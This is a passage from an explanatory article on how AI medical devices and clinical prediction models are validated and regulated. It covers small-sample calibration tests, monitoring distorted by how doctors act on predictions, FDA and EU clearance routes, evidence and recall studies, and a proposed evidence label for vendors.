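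A smaller test is not worthless, but it can only deliver bad news. The uncertainty in an O:E ratio depends mostly on the number of events, according to a standard formula given by Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*. Suppose a model expects exactly as many events as occur, and 5% of patients have the outcome:

| Events | Patients | 95% confidence interval for an O:E ratio of 1 |
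|---|---|---|
| 20 | 400 | 0.65 to 1.53 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.83 to 1.21 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 0.87 to 1.14 |

With 20 events, a model can appear perfect even if it seriously overestimates or underestimates risk. But a hospital that used EuroSCORE in 2011 and had average British results would have seen 20 deaths among about 700 patients when the model expected 54. The interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths would have run from 0.24 to 0.57, enough to show that the model badly overestimated risk. In *Validation in prediction research*, Steyerberg dismisses independent tests on very small samples, such as ten patients with three events, as "window-dressing".

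Small hospitals can work around the problem by pooling data with similar hospitals, or by correcting only the model's average risk, which takes far less data than refitting the whole model. They can also use van Leeuwen's method to combine a small local test with results from elsewhere. External validation is therefore most valuable to the hospitals that are least able to run their own tests, which is a strong reason not to replace it.

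### When monitoring misleads

Once doctors act on a model, they change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 60% risk of dying and another 100 a 20% risk. Doctors might respond by giving the high-risk group an effective extra treatment, or by deciding that these patients are beyond help and withdrawing treatment that was working:

| | Before use | Extra treatment | Treatment withdrawn |
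|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the high-risk group | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Deaths in the low-risk group | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| C-statistic | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.25 |

When using the model saves 30 lives, its c-statistic falls sharply and it seems to overestimate risk, but its c-statistic improves when using it leads to 20 more deaths. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) analyse the second kind of case, in which a model harms patients and still discriminates well. The O:E ratio changes in this example, but a hospital can't tell from it whether the cause is the model, the treatment or a change in the patients.

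Updating the model can then make things worse. If doctors give the extra treatment only to patients with an estimated risk above 50%, and the hospital responds to the 30 deaths by lowering the high-risk group's estimate from 60% to 30%, doctors will stop giving the treatment to the people it was saving.

A silent test avoids this because nobody acts on the predictions. Once the model is in use, the hospital has to track treatments and outcomes as well as the model's accuracy. In the example, total deaths either fall from 80 to 50 or rise to 100, which shows whether using the model helped. In a real hospital, death rates also change for other reasons, so the hospital needs a comparison, such as wards that start using the model a few months later.

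How serious the problem is depends on how much doctors change what they do. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis was about as common after the new Epic model was introduced as before, so the model's alerts probably did not prevent enough cases to distort the study's results much.

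## What does regulatory clearance of an AI tool show about its performance?

Van Smeden and his coauthors do not discuss regulators in their 2023 paper, so applying their argument to cleared devices extends it beyond what they wrote. Van Smeden doesn't appear to have commented publicly on FDA-cleared or CE-marked tools elsewhere either. The closest he has come is *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), on which he is last author. It is a general tool for judging the quality, risk of bias and applicability of prediction models. A hospital could use it on a cleared product if the company had published enough about the model.

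Most cleared AI devices analyse or process medical images, and many are not strictly clinical prediction models. The argument still applies to those that detect or diagnose disease, because scanners and patients differ between hospitals, as the hip X-ray network showed.

### What a regulator checks

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk and treats most AI devices as moderate risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), most have reached the market through the 510(k) route. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, in its intended use, technology and performance testing. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, counted 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list up to August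 2024, 877 of which had come through 510(k). Another 22 had used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with nothing to compare them to. Only two had gone through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

A 510(k) application includes test results, but the company need not have tested the device prospectively on patients. The older device used for comparison may have reached the market by comparison with a still older one. FDA rules don't prohibit comparison with a device that its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled, as Windecker and colleagues point out.

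Equivalence to an older program is also a weak basis for predicting how a new program will perform elsewhere. Suppose both have a c-statistic of 0.85 on the same X-rays from two hospitals. They may still rely on different features of the images, so one could do much worse than the other on X-rays from a third hospital's scanner.

The Congressional Research Service says the FDA evaluates a device "at a point in time" and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Such an evaluation is close to what van Smeden and his coauthors called a snapshot, and performance can drift even if the device never changes.

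In the European Union, a manufacturer uses the CE mark to declare that a device meets the legal requirements for a stated purpose. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body must check this. EU law is stricter about using evidence from another product. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy on device law, the two products must be technically equivalent, including in their algorithms. Britain's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), likewise treats the stated purpose as a core principle, according to its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*. A tool cleared only for adults in emergency departments is not cleared for children on a ward, even if it might work well there.

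None of these systems tells a hospital how accurate the tool will be on its own patients.

### What "validated" can mean

A buyer who reads "clinically validated, FDA-cleared" in a brochure could take it to mean any of these:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The tool was accurate in the test data | A sound study that reports discrimination and calibration |
| The tool is accurate in this hospital now | Recent results from this hospital's patients |
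| Patients do better when doctors use the tool | A comparison of outcomes with and without it |

A tool can be accurate and still do nothing for patients. Imagine an AI that finds 90 of 100 fractures in a hospital where radiologists already find 95, including all of those 90. A local validation would confirm that it works, yet it would not help the radiologists find a single extra fracture. (It might save them time, which is a different benefit and needs its own test.)

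Clearance bears mainly on accuracy in the test data. Even on that point, the public record is often thin.

### How much evidence is public

Windecker and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public documents on 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 of them. The documents stated that 218 devices had no such study and were unclear about the other 180. Among the 505, the documents described 193 studies as retrospective, 41 as prospective without randomisation and 12 as randomised, and gave no design for the remaining 259.

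Most of the documents lacked basic results. Only 82 of the 505 devices had a published c-statistic, and 183 had a figure for sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the device correctly identifies. The researchers did not collect data on calibration. They used only the FDA website, so a device with no study there may have a good one in a journal.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence of benefit to patients. They took every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and searched for registered trials and publications:

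| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial evaluated patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

The main outcome in 28 of the 34 trials was a measure such as diagnostic accuracy, rather than a patient-centred outcome such as death, serious illness, readmission, everyday functioning or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 trials, and only nine of the 34 had more than 500 participants.

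The figure of 34 probably undercounts prospective testing. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials mainly through links on the FDA's page for each device, so they could easily miss a trial that nobody had registered or linked, or that a university ran after clearance. Windecker and colleagues found 53 devices with a prospective study, including randomised ones, on a list only two thirds as long. However, Abulibdeh and colleagues class four of their 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective in design.

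The figure of three is harder to explain away, but the study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it can't show whether AI devices are unusually poorly tested. The researchers also didn't sort the devices by risk. More than three quarters are for radiology, and some radiology software only makes images clearer or measures an organ. Few people would want a trial with deaths as the outcome for such software. The lack of such evidence is much more serious for software that determines which patients a doctor sees first.

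The public record rarely supports the claim that a cleared device improves patients' health, but it also doesn't show that these devices fail to do so.

### Are untested devices recalled more often?

If missing evidence matters, devices cleared without it should have more problems later. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database. Companies had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of these recalls came within a year of clearance.

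Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the recall odds of those from private companies.

This association doesn't prove that a lack of testing caused the recalls. The researchers did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to an algorithm's accuracy. Large companies may also have more customers to notice and report faults. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. Of the 182 events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, while the rest had causes such as delays and physical hazards. A model that overestimates risk by a third in one hospital would probably never lead to a recall, because nobody would notice.

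A later study suggests that recall rates are strongly related to whether a device includes hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the same 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had described. Companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. But they had also recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices.

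When Ren and colleagues accounted for these and other features together, most of the threefold difference disappeared. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 4.9% without a clinical study (95% interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%), so both estimates are very uncertain. Devices whose documents left it unclear whether there had been a study were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study, but the interval of 0.84 to 3.52 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

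Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that missing information is associated with more recalls. They used a lenient standard, counting a factor as raising the risk if there was at least an 80% probability that it did. But they also adjusted for safety problems that users and companies had reported, which would hide part of a real effect if poor testing leads to such problems and the problems lead to recalls. Only 43 devices were recalled, too few to settle whether missing information is linked to recalls.

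### What happens after clearance

By December 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, and it was paying more attention to how they perform in use. In September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure this. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*, the agency wrote that companies mostly test AI devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests do not effectively predict how a device will behave in practice. Van Smeden's group agrees with the FDA on this point.

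The FDA has done more than other regulators to make it easier to change a model. A company normally needs a new application for a significant change. Since 2022, US law has let a company include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The agency published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. Under such a plan, one clearance can cover several versions of a model with different performance.

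Monitoring is less advanced. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in the real world. Participating hospitals will provide 12 months of data, and ECRI will test selected devices in its laboratory and publish results on a public dashboard, according to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026). Two weeks earlier, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, was still looking for hospitals and had given no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

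The project could supply results for the same device from many hospitals, which clearance lacks. It will be less useful for detecting drift, because 12 months of data could easily look reassuring, as the early results did for the Veterans Health Administration's risk score. The hospitals that volunteer may also be the ones that already manage their AI tools well.

In the EU, device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and to issue field safety notices when they correct a fault. National regulators publish these notices. But there is no dedicated public list of CE-marked AI devices, as Windecker and colleagues note, so it is hard to repeat the American counts for Europe. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, which include most AI medical devices. A regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties for medical devices until 2 August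 2028, according to the Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*.

The British government laid its own regulations on monitoring medical devices after they are sold before Parliament in October 2024, and they took effect in June 2025, according to ICLG's *Digital Health 2025* (2025). The MHRA has also run a programme to work through regulatory problems with developers of AI devices. It accepts in its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* that existing rules were not designed for the questions AI raises. In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) sees a shift in 2026 from approval towards real-world use in Britain, the EU and the US, but expects patients to benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it.

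All of this applies only to tools that someone treats as medical devices. *Hidden risks of predictive models in healthcare* (Alderman, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines predictive models in Britain, many of which are free to use. According to Future Medicine's *Predictive Health Models* (2025), which covers that analysis, many developers don't realise that their software legally counts as a medical device. Their models then go unregulated in practice, so a doctor may be using a risk calculator that no regulator has looked at, and hardly anyone re-evaluates these models as care changes.

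The US Congress has exempted certain programs from medical device rules if they give doctors recommendations and let the doctor independently review the reasons. Hospitals also build models for their own use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants a separate set of rules for models from academic medical centres, rather than treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

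### The case against demanding more

Stricter requirements would have drawbacks, and some people who worry about them also accept that the evidence is poor. Coleman (2026), writing for the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, acknowledges that many cleared devices lack robust clinical evaluation, but warns against slowing progress or "mandating an ineffective remedy". Joseph Alderman told Future Medicine that regulators might build barriers so high that nobody could create newer, better models. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) similarly warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Small companies might suffer most. *Beyond the Algorithm*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, contends that regulating devices throughout their life raises barriers to entry and concentrates the market.

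Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that, after clearance, companies should run trials with at least 2,000 patients and outcomes that matter to patients, but a trial of that size could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose a tool reduces deaths from 5% to 4%, which would be a major achievement. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the reduction. For the usual 80% chance, the trial would need about 13,500 patients in total. The company might well have replaced the version being tested by the time such a trial ended, a problem that Abulibdeh and colleagues recognise.

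Van Smeden's argument partly supports the critics. Even a very large trial before clearance would show only how the tool performed when it was tested, and companies might do more good by spending the money on monitoring.

But these objections apply to expensive new trials and hardly apply to making companies publish the results they already have. A company that tested its device at three hospitals could report the number of patients, the c-statistic and a calibration plot for each at almost no cost and without delaying the device. It makes sense to require such reporting for every device and to reserve large outcome trials for tools that could do serious harm if doctors relied on them.

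People also disagree about who should evaluate AI tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that organisations of healthcare providers want the FDA to hold companies responsible for the performance of devices based on generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That is reasonable for testing before sale. Afterwards, a company can't measure accuracy at a hospital unless the hospital shares its patients' outcomes, so neither side can do the evaluation alone.

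### A better claim

Schabacker has suggested that suppliers should provide something like a nutrition label, so that hospitals can judge which evidence applies to their patients. For an invented tool that warns of deterioration on hospital wards, "clinically validated, FDA-cleared" could become:

> In March 2026, the FDA cleared version 2.1 of the model through the 510(k) route to help doctors identify adults on general wards who may need intensive care within 24 hours. We tested this version on the 2025 records of 12,000 patients at eight US hospitals, of whom 600 needed intensive care. The average c-statistic was 0.80. The model predicted 667 cases, so it overestimated risk slightly (O:E ratio 0.90, calibration slope 0.92). In a similar hospital, we expect a c-statistic between 0.69 and 0.91 and an O:E ratio between 0.59 and 1.37. We have not tested whether patients do better when doctors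 use the model.

The ranges are prediction intervals. The interval for the c-statistic assumes a standard error of 0.02 and a standard deviation between hospitals of 0.05, a typical value for the cardiovascular models that van Leeuwen and colleagues studied. The interval for the O:E ratio comes from the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, with an invented standard deviation of 0.2. With only eight hospitals, both would be rough estimates.

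A hospital can use these numbers to plan. If the model predicts that 100 of its patients will need intensive care, the actual number could be from 59 to 137, so the hospital should check calibration on its own patients before it chooses an alert threshold. The hospital can also see that the company tested the model only on past records from the United States. If the company releases version 2.2 under a change plan that the FDA has accepted, the clearance will still apply, but the company will need new performance figures for that version.

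A company without such results could still honestly write, "The FDA cleared version 2.1 as substantially equivalent to an earlier device, and we have not done a clinical performance study." According to the FDA's public documents, that description would have been accurate for more than 200 of the 903 devices.
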